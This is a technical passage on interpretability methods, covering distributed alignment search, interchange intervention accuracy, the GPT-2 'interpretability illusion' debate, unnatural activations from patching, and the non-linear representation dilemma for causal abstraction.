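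In another experiment, Li and colleagues examined a subspace in Llama 3.1 8B that was supposed to carry the language spoken in a city. Its overall IIA on new examples was only 14.3%, although it was about 98% among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones. These high scores don't show that the subspace carries language, because a swap between two cities with the same language should change nothing and succeeds as long as it does no damage. Li and colleagues therefore treat this case as a failure. The subspace separates a few large groups of cities, but it doesn't carry language as a variable that can be moved from one group to another.

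## A name-order subspace in GPT-2 and the dispute over misleading patches

The BERT experiment raised the possibility that a subspace could have the wrong label and still pass every swap. A more basic worry is that the network may not use the subspace at all when it runs normally. In November 2023, Makelov and colleagues showed that a patch can change a network's output in the expected way by switching on a direction that ordinary inputs leave unchanged. Their main example was a sentence-completion task in GPT-2 Small. Several researchers behind DAS disputed their interpretation.

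### Which name comes next

The prompts look like "When Mary and John went shopping, John gave a drink to". The expected next word is "Mary", the indirect object, because John is already the subject. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced GPT-2's answer to 26 attention heads and sorted them into seven classes. Researchers have since reused the task in benchmarks and in work on nonlinear alignment maps.

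One of these classes, the four "S-inhibition" heads in layers 7 and 8, writes a signal into the residual stream at the last word of the prompt. Most of this signal depends on whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. Another class, the "name mover" heads in layers 9 to 11, picks up the signal, attends to the other name and copies that name to the same position.

The position signal has two values, so we can test it with a swap. The base is the prompt above, and the source is the same prompt with "John and Mary" in place of "Mary and John". If we copy only the name order from the source, the name movers should avoid the first name in the base, Mary, and output "John". The right answer to both prompts is "Mary", so the patch can't produce "John" by copying the source's answer.

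A single direction should be enough to represent a variable with two values. Makelov and colleagues therefore used DAS to look for one at each of two sites in layer 8, which lies between most of the heads that write the signal and those that read it. The sites were the residual stream and the hidden layer of the MLP, the feedforward block that follows the attention heads. Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from this MLP, so a successful patch there would be suspicious.

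### How a patch can use an idle direction

The MLP's hidden activation has 3,072 entries, and a matrix $W$ turns them into the 768 numbers that the MLP adds to the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation therefore have no effect on anything later. They form the null space of $W$, the set of vectors that $W$ sends to zero. Only the dimensions perpendicular to it, which form the row space, affect the output.

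With a single unit vector $v$, the subspace patch is $h' = h_b + \big(v^\top(h_s - h_b)\big)\,v$. It changes the output only if the source and the base differ along $v$ and later layers respond to a change along $v$. The objection is that $v$ can get these two properties from two unrelated directions. Let $d$ be a unit vector in the null space along which activations differ with the name order. Let $e$ be a perpendicular unit vector that can steer the output but along which natural activations barely vary. Makelov and colleagues call $d$ "disconnected" and $e$ "dormant". For the mixture $v = (d + e)/\sqrt{2}$, we can drop the terms with $e^\top(h_s - h_b)$ and $Wd$, which are about zero and exactly zero. This leaves

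$$Wh' = Wh_b + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(d^\top(h_s - h_b)\big)\,We$$

The difference between the source and the base along $d$ sets the size of the change, and the part of the change along $e$ affects the output. A patch along $d$ alone would have no effect because $W$ removes it, and a patch along $e$ alone would have almost none because the source and the base hardly differ there. If the patch direction mixes $d$ and $e$ with weights $\cos\alpha$ and $\sin\alpha$, the change along $e$ is proportional to $\cos\alpha\sin\alpha$, so the effect is strongest at 45 degrees, where the weights are equal.

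A network with three hidden units shows the effect. Its input weights are $w_1 = (1, 0, 1)$ and its output weights are $w_2 = (0, 2, 1)$. An input $x$ gives the hidden state $(x, 0, x)$ and the output $2\cdot 0 + x = x$, so the network copies its input. The first unit is disconnected from the output, the second is dormant, and the third alone appears to carry the input to the output. The table shows the results for the base $x = 1$ and the source $x' = 5$.

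| Direction patched | Hidden state after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Equal mixture of first and second | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

For the last row, the source and base states differ by (4, 0, 4). The projection of this difference onto $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ is $4/\sqrt{2}$, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0) and gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had patched the third unit. The two patches also give the same output for every other pair of inputs, so IIA can't separate the two directions.

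### The measurements in GPT-2

In GPT-2, the researchers measured the logit difference, which is the log of how many times more likely the model considers "Mary" than "John". It averages about 3.5, or odds of about 33 to 1. Their main score is the fractional logit-difference decrease (FLDD):

$$\text{FLDD} = 1 - \frac{\text{logit difference after the patch}}{\text{logit difference before the patch}}$$

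A patch with no effect scores 0%. At 100%, the model no longer prefers the right name on average, and above 100% it prefers the wrong one. A second measure is how often the patch flipped the model's top prediction to the wrong name. DAS trained on one set of names, objects, places and sentence templates, and the test used different ones.

To look for the mixture described above, they split each learned direction into a null-space part and a row-space part, then patched along each separately. If the direction carries name order in the ordinary way, patching along the row-space part alone should still work.

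| What the patch replaces | FLDD | Flipped answers |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP hidden layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its effective part only | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its ineffective part only | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its effective part only | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its ineffective part only | 13.9% | 0.4% |

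Replacing the whole MLP activation made GPT-2 slightly more confident in the right name. But patching only the learned direction inside that activation removed almost half the logit difference, and most of this effect disappeared when the patch left out the part of the direction that $W$ ignores. Similarly, with 100 dimensions instead of one, FLDD in the MLP was 62% and fell to 17% when the patch treated the two parts of each direction as separate directions.

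The residual-stream direction passed the test. Every direction in the residual stream can affect some later layer, so the researchers counted a part as ineffective if the query weights of three name mover heads map it to zero. This is only an approximation, which is why the "ineffective" part still had some effect. Better evidence came from two measurements showing that the S-inhibition heads write to this direction and the name mover heads read from it. The direction had a cosine similarity of 0.78 to the one that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention between the two names, compared with about 0.03 for random vectors. The S-inhibition heads were also the only heads whose output along the direction changed with the name order.

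To test whether the MLP's learned weights matter, Makelov and colleagues built a substitute MLP with random weights, scaled so its output had the usual size, and ran DAS on its hidden layer. They left the real MLP in place and added only the change that the patch made to the random MLP's output. The resulting direction lowered the logit difference even more than the one found in the real MLP. Random weights contain no learned information about names, so the effect must come from the layer's place between the writers and the readers. The researchers therefore expect most MLPs in such a position to contain a similar direction.

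They found a similar effect with facts in the larger GPT-2 XL. A single MLP direction could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", using a prompt about the Colosseum as the source. The effect vanished when they kept only the effective part of the direction or replaced the whole MLP activation. They also proved that every such patch has a matching change to the weights,

$$W' = W + ab^\top, \qquad a = \big(v^\top(h_s - h_b)\big)Wv, \qquad b^\top h_b = 1$$

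which produces the same MLP output at the patched token. ROME, a well-known method for editing facts in language models, makes changes of this form. An edit can therefore succeed in a layer that doesn't store the fact. This would explain why earlier researchers found that ROME works about equally well in layers where the fact seems to be absent.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept the algebra but reject the word "illusion". Atticus Geiger, first author on the original DAS paper, had also helped write parts of the Makelov et al. paper.

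Their main technical argument applies the test to the toy network's third unit, which everyone agrees carries $x$. The direction (0, 0, 1) splits into an ineffective part (0, −0.4, 0.8) and an effective part (0, 0.4, 0.2). With the same base and source as before, the effective part adds 0.8 × (0, 0.4, 0.2) to the hidden state, and the output is 1.8 instead of 5. By this test, the accepted direction is also an illusion.

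In the toy network, real inputs can only produce activations on the line through (1, 0, 1). In general, training doesn't force the activations that real inputs can produce to be perpendicular to what later layers ignore, so a faithful direction will usually have a part in the null space. Wu and colleagues agree that directions like the one in the MLP are probably common. They call this a simple fact about the geometry of representations, and think interpretability methods should be able to discover it.

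They also point out that the toy network copies its input in more than one way. If we take the equal mixture as the first axis and the perpendicular direction in the same plane as the second, the output becomes

$$x - x + x$$

with one term for each new axis. Swapping the first term gives 5 − 1 + 1 = 5, just as swapping the third does. On this view, the mixture carries $x$ and the second axis normally cancels it. The original paper has a similar example in its appendix, where a rotation gives the mixture the role of the third unit.

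They argue that the search on GPT-2 failed because it flipped only 4.2% of answers. The model gets about 92% of these prompts right, and their own work on Alpaca found IIA of around 85%. They consider FLDD a poor substitute because it measures a ratio. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, FLDD is about 50% even though the model's answer stays the same. They also warn that activations can vary strongly with a concept without having any causal role, so plots of how the two parts vary with name order are weak evidence.

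They say the experiment on facts breaks two ordinary rules. It fitted a separate direction to each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, and it could support only the trivial algorithm that returns the source's answer.

Wu and colleagues then ran DAS on the name task themselves. In layer 8 they got an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, almost the same as before. The attention output of that layer reached about 48%. Single heads scored 0%, including heads 6 and 10, which Wang and colleagues had identified as writing the position signal. These two heads together scored below 20%. Wu and colleagues concluded that GPT-2 distributes the name order over many heads.

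### Which arguments hold up

The toy calculation is less damaging than it looks, because its result depends on the length of a vector. The reply uses the effective part (0, 0.4, 0.2) at its original length, which is less than one. Makelov and colleagues define their test as a patch along the line that this part spans, which means rescaling it to length one. The patched state is then (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, so the third unit passes, and a footnote in the reply is wrong to state that rescaling would make matters worse.

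This doesn't make the test useful in the toy network, though, because the mixture also passes. The output depends on only one direction, so any vector's effective part, if it has one, lies along that direction. Without the rescaling, both directions fail, with outputs of 1.8 for the third unit and 2.6 for the mixture, so the test can't distinguish them either way. The test is more informative in GPT-2 because the row space has 768 dimensions, but Wu and colleagues are right that a null-space part is not enough reason to reject a direction.

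They are also right that nobody relying on IIA would have announced a discovery at 4.2%. But their example uses probabilities near one half, whereas a typical prompt here starts at 33 to 1 in favour of the right name. An FLDD of 46.7% brings that down to about 6.5 to 1, which is a large change for one direction in one layer. A low IIA also can't show that a component is uninvolved. The single heads in the reply's own experiment scored 0%, yet the experiment shows that they jointly contribute to the signal.

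The criticism of the experiment on facts is fair, because a direction fitted to one pair is weak evidence of how DAS behaves with proper training and test sets. The criticism doesn't affect the proof about weight edits, which holds for any direction.

A researcher who runs DAS usually wants to know whether the model uses a direction when nobody intervenes, and calling the geometry a fact about networks doesn't settle that. A patch along the MLP direction can steer GPT-2, but both teams' results show that the MLP contributes little without intervention. The random-weight experiment is the best evidence that the steering effect doesn't come from anything the MLP learned, and the reply doesn't address it. Saying that the MLP contains two name-order signals that cancel, as in $x - x + x$, would imply that nearly every MLP between a writer and a reader contains such a pair, including MLPs with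 random weights.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, offer a simpler test for such cases, which compares the effect of a learned patch with the effect of patching the whole activation at the same site. They prove that if the network responds roughly linearly, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of the activation add up to the effect of patching the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect.

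The dormant and disconnected pair is a special case. Suppose the source differs from the base by (1, 0), while the output depends only on the second coordinate. Patching the whole state has no effect. Patching along one diagonal adds (½, ½) and changes the output by ½. Patching along the other diagonal adds (½, −½) and changes the output by −½. Tanyel and Ayvaz argue that this negative effect only undoes a shift in the second coordinate that the first diagonal patch introduced and the input never causes, so it is not a separate mechanism.

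The comparison gives a clear result for GPT-2's MLP, where the learned direction has an FLDD of 46.7% and the whole layer has −8%. In the residual stream, the learned direction scores 140.7% and the whole state 123.6%, so the direction is well supported, but its score probably overstates what the network does with it. A likely cause is the training objective, which keeps rewarding larger effects. Across fourteen models, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that DAS trained with the usual cross-entropy loss exceeded the effect of the whole-state patch just before the output on almost all tasks. When they trained it to match the effect of replacing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared.

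However, this comparison can miss a misleading direction if patching it happens to have the same effect as patching the whole hidden state. In the toy network, for example, patching the whole hidden state and patching the mixture both give 5. Detecting such a direction requires other evidence, such as which components write to it.

### Activations that no input produces

The state (3, 2, 1) never occurs in the toy network, because every real input gives $(x, 0, x)$. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that patches often create such unnatural activations. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. A patch that takes the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. Among convex shapes, only boxes aligned with the patched coordinates always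 contain the patched activations.

They found the same problem in language models with three common interventions: adding the difference between two class averages, replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction, and Boundless DAS on the Alpaca price check. They compared sets of activations using the earth mover's distance, which is roughly how far the points of one cloud must move to match another. In all three cases, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than a comparison set of natural activations was.

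Many of these departures are harmless. If later layers don't use a direction, an unusual value along it doesn't affect their output. Replacing 3 with 0.2 is also harmless if later layers depend only on the number's sign. Formally, a change $v$ is harmless to a computation $\psi$ if $\psi(x + v) = \psi(x)$ for every natural activation $x$.

A patch is harmful when it activates a pathway that natural inputs don't activate. Grant and colleagues construct a network with three hidden units that outputs class A if any of them is active. Natural inputs from class A activate the first or second unit, inputs from class B activate none, and no natural input activates the third. Adding the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the class-B activation (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The third unit adds the first two numbers and subtracts the other two, so its value becomes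 0.5 and the network answers A. For the other class-B activation in the example, the same patch works through the first unit, as it would for a real member of class A. The network answers A in both cases, so its answers alone don't show which unit the patch activated.

Such a patch can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the network, the patched activation still gives A when a separate context signal is below 0.75, but gives a third class, C, when the signal is above 0.75. Without the patch, the network gives C only when the signal is above 1. Researchers would miss this effect if they never varied the context signal.

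Whether a departure is harmful thus depends on the claim. In the toy network, (3, 2, 1) gives the same output as the natural state (5, 0, 5), so the difference is harmless if we care only about the output. But it undermines a claim about where the network stores $x$, because the patch worked through a unit that is otherwise always zero. The accepted patch also gives an unnatural state, (1, 0, 5), but this differs from (5, 0, 5) only in the unit that the output ignores.

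Patches of whole components can mislead in similar ways. Researchers usually score a proposed circuit by replacing all signals outside it and checking whether the model's output is preserved. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares edited versions of known circuits, all the same size, to test whether this score identifies the one that better reproduces the model's answers on new prompts. On the name task, choosing by score gave the worse of two edited circuits in 6.1% of pairs when the replacement signals came from other prompts, and in 24.7% when they were averages over many prompts. Restoring some of the original signals reversed 96 of 100 persistent errors selected from across all the tasks. The paper's measure of which circuit is better also relies on replaced signals, so it isn't a fully independent standard.

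The remedy that Grant and colleagues propose is to train DAS to produce activations that look natural. For each swap, they collect natural activations from inputs where the variables already have the values that the swap should produce. Their average, $h_{CL}$, becomes a target for the patched activation $h'$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{DAS} + \epsilon\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert h' - h_{CL}\rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(h', h_{CL})\right)$$

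Here $\mathcal{L}_{DAS}$ is the usual loss and $\epsilon$ sets the weight of the new term. In the toy network, the target would be (5, 0, 5). Patching along $(1, 0, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ produces this target exactly, but patching the third unit or the mixture does not.

On the Alpaca price check, a small $\epsilon$ moved the patched activations closer to natural ones without lowering IIA. Another version applies the new term only to the subspaces assigned to variables and drops the usual loss. On artificial data with ten classes, this version cut the distance along the relevant dimensions from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA stayed above 99%. It also helped when the alignment was fitted on one group of classes and tested on another. Over 30 runs, the distance during training explained 73% of the variation in IIA on the new classes.

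Another precaution is to avoid choosing subspaces by their patching effect. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) describes a method that looks for subspaces that carry little information about each other. It argues that activation parts from different inputs can then be combined more or less freely without producing unnatural activations. The misleading mixture would not qualify, because the direction perpendicular to it in the same plane also varies with name order.

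The new loss term needs natural activations for every combination of values that a swap can create. Few inputs in the existing Alpaca dataset met this condition, so Grant and colleagues had to generate inputs that did. They caution that a smaller distance lowers the risk of a hidden pathway but does not eliminate it, and they have no general method for telling a harmful departure from a harmless one.

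## Untrained networks that match an algorithm

Makelov and colleagues steered GPT-2 through a layer with random weights, but the rest of the model was trained. A stricter control leaves the whole network untrained. Such a network has learned no algorithm, so any high IIA found in it must come from the search.

### The control in the original DAS paper

Geiger and colleagues ran this control on the equality task, which presents two pairs of objects and has the answer true if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. They froze networks with random weights, which answered at chance (50%), and used DAS to look for the variables in them. They kept the input at 16 numbers, four per object, and varied the size of the hidden layer. In small networks, DAS could not raise IIA above chance. When the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input, IIA went up.

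The researchers had expected this, because more neurons give DAS more random structure to search through. They took the result as a check that DAS can't build entirely new behaviour from random structure. The result supports that claim for small layers, but much less for large ones. A rotation of $n$ coordinates has $n(n-1)/2$ adjustable angles, which is 120 for 16 neurons and about 1.3 million for 1,600. A wide random layer also computes many different functions of its input, and a weighted sum of enough of them can approximate most simple functions, including whether two objects match.

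Chance is therefore too low a baseline for a search in a wide layer, even when the search only allows rotations. A better baseline is the result of the same search on an untrained copy of the network. Wu and colleagues made this comparison in the Alpaca study, where alignments fitted to an untrained LLaMA failed on new prompts.

### A theorem about unrestricted maps

The definition of causal abstraction allows alignment maps other than rotations, including nonlinear ones. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be any invertible function, then under five assumptions, every algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves it. For any such algorithm and network, some choice of maps therefore gives an IIA of 100%.

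The assumptions are fairly mild:

- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This holds for text and digital images, but not for networks that accept arbitrary real numbers.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input. A layer that sets negative numbers to zero can violate this. For transformers with random real-valued weights, however, Sutter and colleagues prove that it holds with probability 1.
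- In every layer, each possible answer has some activation that leads to it without a tie. Language models with large vocabularies might have words they can never output, but this seems to be rare in practice.
- The network has enough room for the algorithm. Each variable gets a coordinate of its own, in an order that fits the order of the computation, and every layer has at least one coordinate to spare.
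- The network answers every input correctly.

We can illustrate the construction with the two-neuron AND network from earlier, which outputs true (T) when $h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$ is above zero. A perverse algorithm for the same task first computes a variable $V$, which is true if exactly one of the inputs $P$ and $Q$ is true. It then outputs true if $P$ is true and $V$ is false. This algorithm always gives the right answer, but the network's hidden layer only rotates its inputs and never computes $V$. The table shows what the algorithm outputs when $V$ comes from the source and $P$ from the base.

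| Base | Source F, F | Source F, T | Source T, F | Source T, T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F, F | F | F | F | F |
| F, T | F | F | F | F |
| T, F | T | F | F | T |
| T, T | T | F | F | T |

To make the network match the algorithm, we number its four hidden states from 1 to 4 in the order of the table and choose an alignment map that sets both new coordinates to that number. For example, the state for (T, F) becomes (3, 3). We assign the first coordinate to $V$ and leave the second unassigned. Each coordinate alone identifies the whole input, so we can read $V$ off the first and $P$ off the second.

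A swap takes the first number from the source and the second from the base. With (T, F) as the base and (F, F) as the source, the result is (1, 3). No input produces this pair, so we can choose which hidden state it stands for. The answer in the table is T, so we pick an unused state with a positive score, such as $h_1 = 2$ and $h_2 = 1$, which has a score of 1.2. We assign two of the other eleven mixed pairs to states with positive scores and the remaining nine to states with negative scores. All sixteen swaps then match the algorithm.

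No rotation can do the same, because swapping from (F, F) into (T, F) along any single direction raises the score by at most about 0.07, and changing the output requires an increase of more than 0.52.

The full proof extends this idea to infinitely many inputs and many layers. Because the inputs are countable and the points on a line are not, every natural activation can have its own number in every coordinate. The swaps create only countably many new combinations, while each answer has an uncountable region of activations that lead to it, so there is always an unused one to assign. The proof then repeats this step for the next layer.

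The alignment map in this construction is a lookup table. It identifies the base and the source, looks up the algorithm's answer, and supplies an activation that the later layers already turn into that answer. The network only needs to produce a distinct activation for each input and be able to produce each output.

The theorem does not strictly cover untrained networks, because they do not solve the task. But the proof needs correct answers only for activations that the network produces by itself, because the map cannot change their effect. For activations mixed from different inputs, we can choose the map to give any answer. Most tests of IIA swap between different inputs, so a network that fails the task can still have a high IIA.

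### What flexible maps found

A map that exists in theory may still be impossible to learn, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps of increasing flexibility. The least flexible was the identity map, which leaves the neurons as they are and only chooses which of them to assign to each variable. The next was an orthogonal matrix, the kind of map DAS normally uses. The most flexible was a reversible residual network, or RevNet. Each of its layers splits a vector into two halves and updates each half using the other:

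$$y_1 = x_1 + F(x_2), \qquad y_2 = x_2 + G(y_1)$$

Here $F$ and $G$ are small neural networks. Subtracting the same terms in reverse order recovers $x_1$ and $x_2$ exactly, however complicated $F$ and $G$ are. More or wider layers make the map more flexible.

They first trained a network with three layers of 16 neurons on the equality task, where it answered more than 99% of inputs correctly. For each algorithm, they trained the maps on 1.28 million swaps and tested them on 10,000 others. With orthogonal maps, IIA for the two equalities fell sharply by the third layer, as in the original DAS paper. With a ten-layer RevNet, this pattern disappeared and IIA was close to perfect in every layer.

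The low linear scores had suggested that the network merges the two equalities into one answer as it computes. The RevNet result shows that the later layers still contain enough information to tell the equalities apart, although no rotation can isolate it. The earlier conclusion about where the network stores the equalities therefore holds only for linearly encoded variables.

IIA for the algorithm that stores the first object's identity remained at about 50% under all three kinds of map, which seems to contradict the theorem. Sutter and colleagues checked 1.28 million inputs and found no two with the same activation, so the layer had not lost the object's identity. The RevNet reached an IIA above 99% on its training swaps when it had only 1,000 of them, but stayed below 55% on them with the full training set. They concluded that the required map exists but is too complicated for a RevNet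 of this size.

The distances between activations suggest what makes the map complicated. Among the sampled inputs, the closest pair in the third layer that agreed on both equalities was about 45 times closer together than the closest pair that disagreed on at least one. In the input, the ratio was only about two. The network squeezes together inputs that differ only in which objects they contain, so a map has to make very fine distinctions to recover the objects. A test that uses a moderately flexible map can therefore still rule out some algorithms, even though a test with an unrestricted map cannot.

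The results for untrained networks were more worrying. In the first layer of an equality network with random weights, the most flexible map reached an IIA of over 80% for the two equalities. During training, simpler maps gradually reached higher scores too.

The same happened in language models. Sutter and colleagues used the indirect object task from the previous section and four Pythia models, with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Pythia is useful for this because its developers released copies saved at many points during training. The algorithm's only variable was the name order. The score counted only the choice between the two names in the prompt, so guessing would give 50%.

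Only the two larger models ever learned the task, but before any training, a RevNet applied to the middle layer aligned the algorithm perfectly with all four. After training, the alignment was worse in the two smallest models. The researchers suggest that small models "saturate" late in training, so that their activations concentrate in a few directions and the information becomes harder for the RevNet to extract.

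The search was repeated on the largest model at different stages of training. The model started to get the task right around step 3,000. An eight-layer RevNet had a nearly perfect IIA from the start. A four-layer RevNet did almost as well, apart from a dip at step 1,000, and RevNets with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later. The IIA of orthogonal maps never reached 100%. It rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy and came close to 100% only at the end of training.

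### Existence, learning and new inputs

The theorem proves that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from a limited number of examples or that a learned map will work on inputs outside the training set. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting, because building it requires complete information about the network and every swap.

They also tested whether the learned maps depend on familiar inputs. When the training and test prompts for the indirect object task used different names, IIA on the test prompts was low. This makes sense if the map has learned which activations make the upper layers prefer one particular name over another. By contrast, the direction that Makelov and colleagues fitted in GPT-2's residual stream still worked on new names. The two experiments used different models, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests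 that the direction represents something more general than a list of names.

An untrained network can still score well on new inputs, though. The equality task uses random vectors as objects, so the test inputs were new in that experiment too, and the random network still scored over 80%. Sutter and colleagues say it is an open question why such maps generalise at all. The test is more demanding when the new inputs differ more from the old ones.

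They call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. If we allow only linear maps, we may miss variables that a network encodes non-linearly, but if we allow all maps, every algorithm fits. Between these extremes, a more complex map usually gives a higher IIA, and there is no accepted principle for deciding how much complexity to allow.

Researchers had the same argument about probes, the small classifiers they train to read a concept off a network's activations. A powerful probe can compute the concept itself, so its success is weak evidence about the network. Some proposed measuring how well a probe can memorise arbitrary labels, and others proposed reporting its accuracy together with its complexity, but the debate never produced a standard answer. The RevNet results show that interventions have the same problem, although they seemed to avoid it by testing whether a change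 to the activation affects the output. A flexible map can compute the concept itself, as a flexible probe can, and then choose an activation that has the right effect.

### A philosophical reply

Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a version of this problem decades ago. They argued that if any mapping from physical states to computational states counts, even very simple objects implement complicated computations. David Chalmers replied in 1996 that the mapping must also match the object's parts, and the causal relations between them, to those of the computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) point out in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that Sutter and colleagues' theorem is a stronger argument of the same kind. The alignments it guarantees respect causal relations, so Chalmers's condition does not exclude them.

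They accept the result but deny that it makes causal abstraction useless. In their view, a network implements an algorithm if some invertible map makes all the interventions match, however contrived the map is. Such a map gives complete control over the network in terms of the algorithm's variables. But they think a true claim that a network implements an algorithm in this sense may explain very little.

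They base this on what people usually want from an explanation. Researchers have seen only a small sample of a model's behaviour, and they want to know what it will do on other inputs or after further training. Often the task has no exact definition. Suppose a child can judge whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation. If she does this by checking whether each pair matches and comparing the results, she should also succeed when arrows replace the faces, provided she can tell up from down. This hypothesis about her method predicts something new and could turn out to be false, whereas a lookup table of her past answers fits the same data but predicts nothing about arrows.

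This is a reasonable account of why a contrived alignment seems worthless, and it gives researchers something to test. But it doesn't specify in advance which maps to allow, and Geiger and colleagues expect the right restriction to vary with the system and the task. They also overstate how hard the contrived maps are to find. They write that even multi-layer reversible networks could not learn them, which is true for the algorithm that stores the first object's identity, but the maps for the two equalities and for the Pythia models scored very well.

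### Several algorithms for one network

The same paper uses a small circuit to show how recoding can change the algorithm we attribute to a system. The circuit solves the equality task with two intermediate variables. $D_1$ records whether the first pair matches. $D_2$ computes the final answer directly from all four objects, and the output copies $D_2$. Nothing depends on $D_1$, and the circuit never checks the second pair separately.

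The final answer is true exactly when the two pairs agree, so we can work out whether the second pair matches by comparing $D_1$ with $D_2$. We can therefore describe the circuit with two new variables:

$$B_1 = D_1, \qquad B_2 = (D_1 = D_2)$$

In these terms, the circuit follows the natural algorithm, which checks each pair and compares the results. Suppose the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so that $D_1$ is true and $D_2$ is false. If we set $B_1$ to false and keep $B_2$ false, then $D_1$ becomes false and $D_2$ must become true. The output changes to true, as the natural algorithm requires, but only because the recoding also writes a new value into $D_2$. Changing $D_1$ alone would not have changed the output.

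We can also use the recoding in reverse, to redescribe a network that checks the two pairs separately as one that computes the first equality and the final answer. Swaps can't distinguish the two descriptions unless we restrict which recodings are allowed. Requiring a linear recoding would exclude this one, because whether two true-or-false values are equal is not a linear function of them.

Sutter and colleagues report that Méloux and colleagues, in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), showed that several algorithms can align with one network, and that one algorithm can align with several subspaces of the same network. A researcher who finds a good alignment therefore can't assume that the algorithm, or its location in the network, is the only one that fits.

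Choosing the algorithm with the highest IIA doesn't always resolve the ambiguity. A network might follow the natural algorithm except for one pair of different objects, which it treats as the same. A second algorithm with this exception built in would have perfect IIA. Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that the simpler algorithm may still be the better explanation. It lets us explain the wrong answer by saying that the network misrepresents the two objects as the same, whereas the second algorithm treats the error as part of the intended computation.

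### Recodings that keep concepts separate

Two trained models may represent the same concept in a group, or block, of coordinates but use different coordinates inside the block. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) start with a causal abstraction that assigns each concept to its own block and ask which changes of representation are guaranteed to preserve every abstraction of this form.

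They prove that a recoding preserves every such abstraction if it consists of any invertible change within each block, followed by any rearrangement of compatible coordinates, as long as we keep track of where each block ends up. Any other recoding breaks at least one of these abstractions, though it may preserve others.

Their example of a harmful recoding uses two concepts with values 0 and 1, each in a coordinate of its own:

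$$(x_1, x_2) \mapsto (x_1 \oplus x_2,\ x_2)$$

The symbol $\oplus$ gives 1 if the two values differ and 0 if they are the same. In the original coordinates, writing 0 into $x_1$ sets the first concept to 0. In the new coordinates, the same intervention copies the second coordinate into the first instead of setting it to a fixed value, and recovering the first concept requires both coordinates. The recoding of the equality circuit mixes its variables in much the same way.

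This result allows any invertible function inside a block, however non-linear, but a simple rotation that mixes two blocks falls outside the safe class. On this account, the danger comes from maps that mix concepts, whether or not they are linear.

The theorem does not solve the dilemma, because it takes the blocks and the original abstraction as given. The lookup-table construction also puts each variable in its own coordinate, so it would be an acceptable starting point for the theorem. Zaghw and colleagues state this limitation and list finding the blocks as an open problem. Their result makes it easier to see which assumption an alignment depends on. If a study fixes the blocks beforehand, its conclusion about what they mean is only as well supported as the reasons for choosing them.

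They also tested in a small experiment whether edits carry over between separately trained models. They generated artificial data from two pairs of hidden factors and trained autoencoders (networks that compress and rebuild their input) with one block for each pair. One autoencoder served as the reference, and four of the ten others rebuilt the data well enough to use. The researchers changed a concept in the reference model and translated the edited block into the corresponding block of each of those four. The outputs were close to correct, with a normalised error of at most 0.012, compared with about 0.008 for simply rebuilding the data. Conditions were favourable because the autoencoders had the same structure as the process that generated the data, and the researchers used labelled examples to identify the blocks.

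### Should the map be linear?

The best argument for linear maps is that most components of a network begin by taking weighted sums of their input, so they can pick up a variable in one step if it lies along a direction or in a subspace. A variable that takes an eight-layer RevNet to extract is much less accessible to the next layer. Neuroscientists often use a similar rule of thumb when they look for information that one brain area could pass to another.

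The Pythia results fit this argument. Orthogonal maps scored well only once the model could do the task, whereas the eight-layer RevNet scored just as well before training. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards the linear representation hypothesis for this task, but that they can't formally justify the inference. The IIA of the orthogonal maps was also sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even these maps may have learned part of the task.

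Geiger, Harding and Icard add that there is no known case of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable non-linearly. The circular code for the days of the week is no exception, because it lies in a plane. This evidence would be stronger if non-linear maps had been widely tried, but the studies they list, on topics from arithmetic to syntax, all assume that a linear map will find the variable if it exists.

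Csordás and colleagues (2024) found counterexamples in smaller networks. They trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to repeat sequences of symbols. Some of the networks stored each symbol as a direction and its position as the order of magnitude along that direction. If a symbol appeared twice, both occurrences were stored along the same direction, so no subspace corresponded to a single position. DAS with a rotation can't separate variables stored this way.

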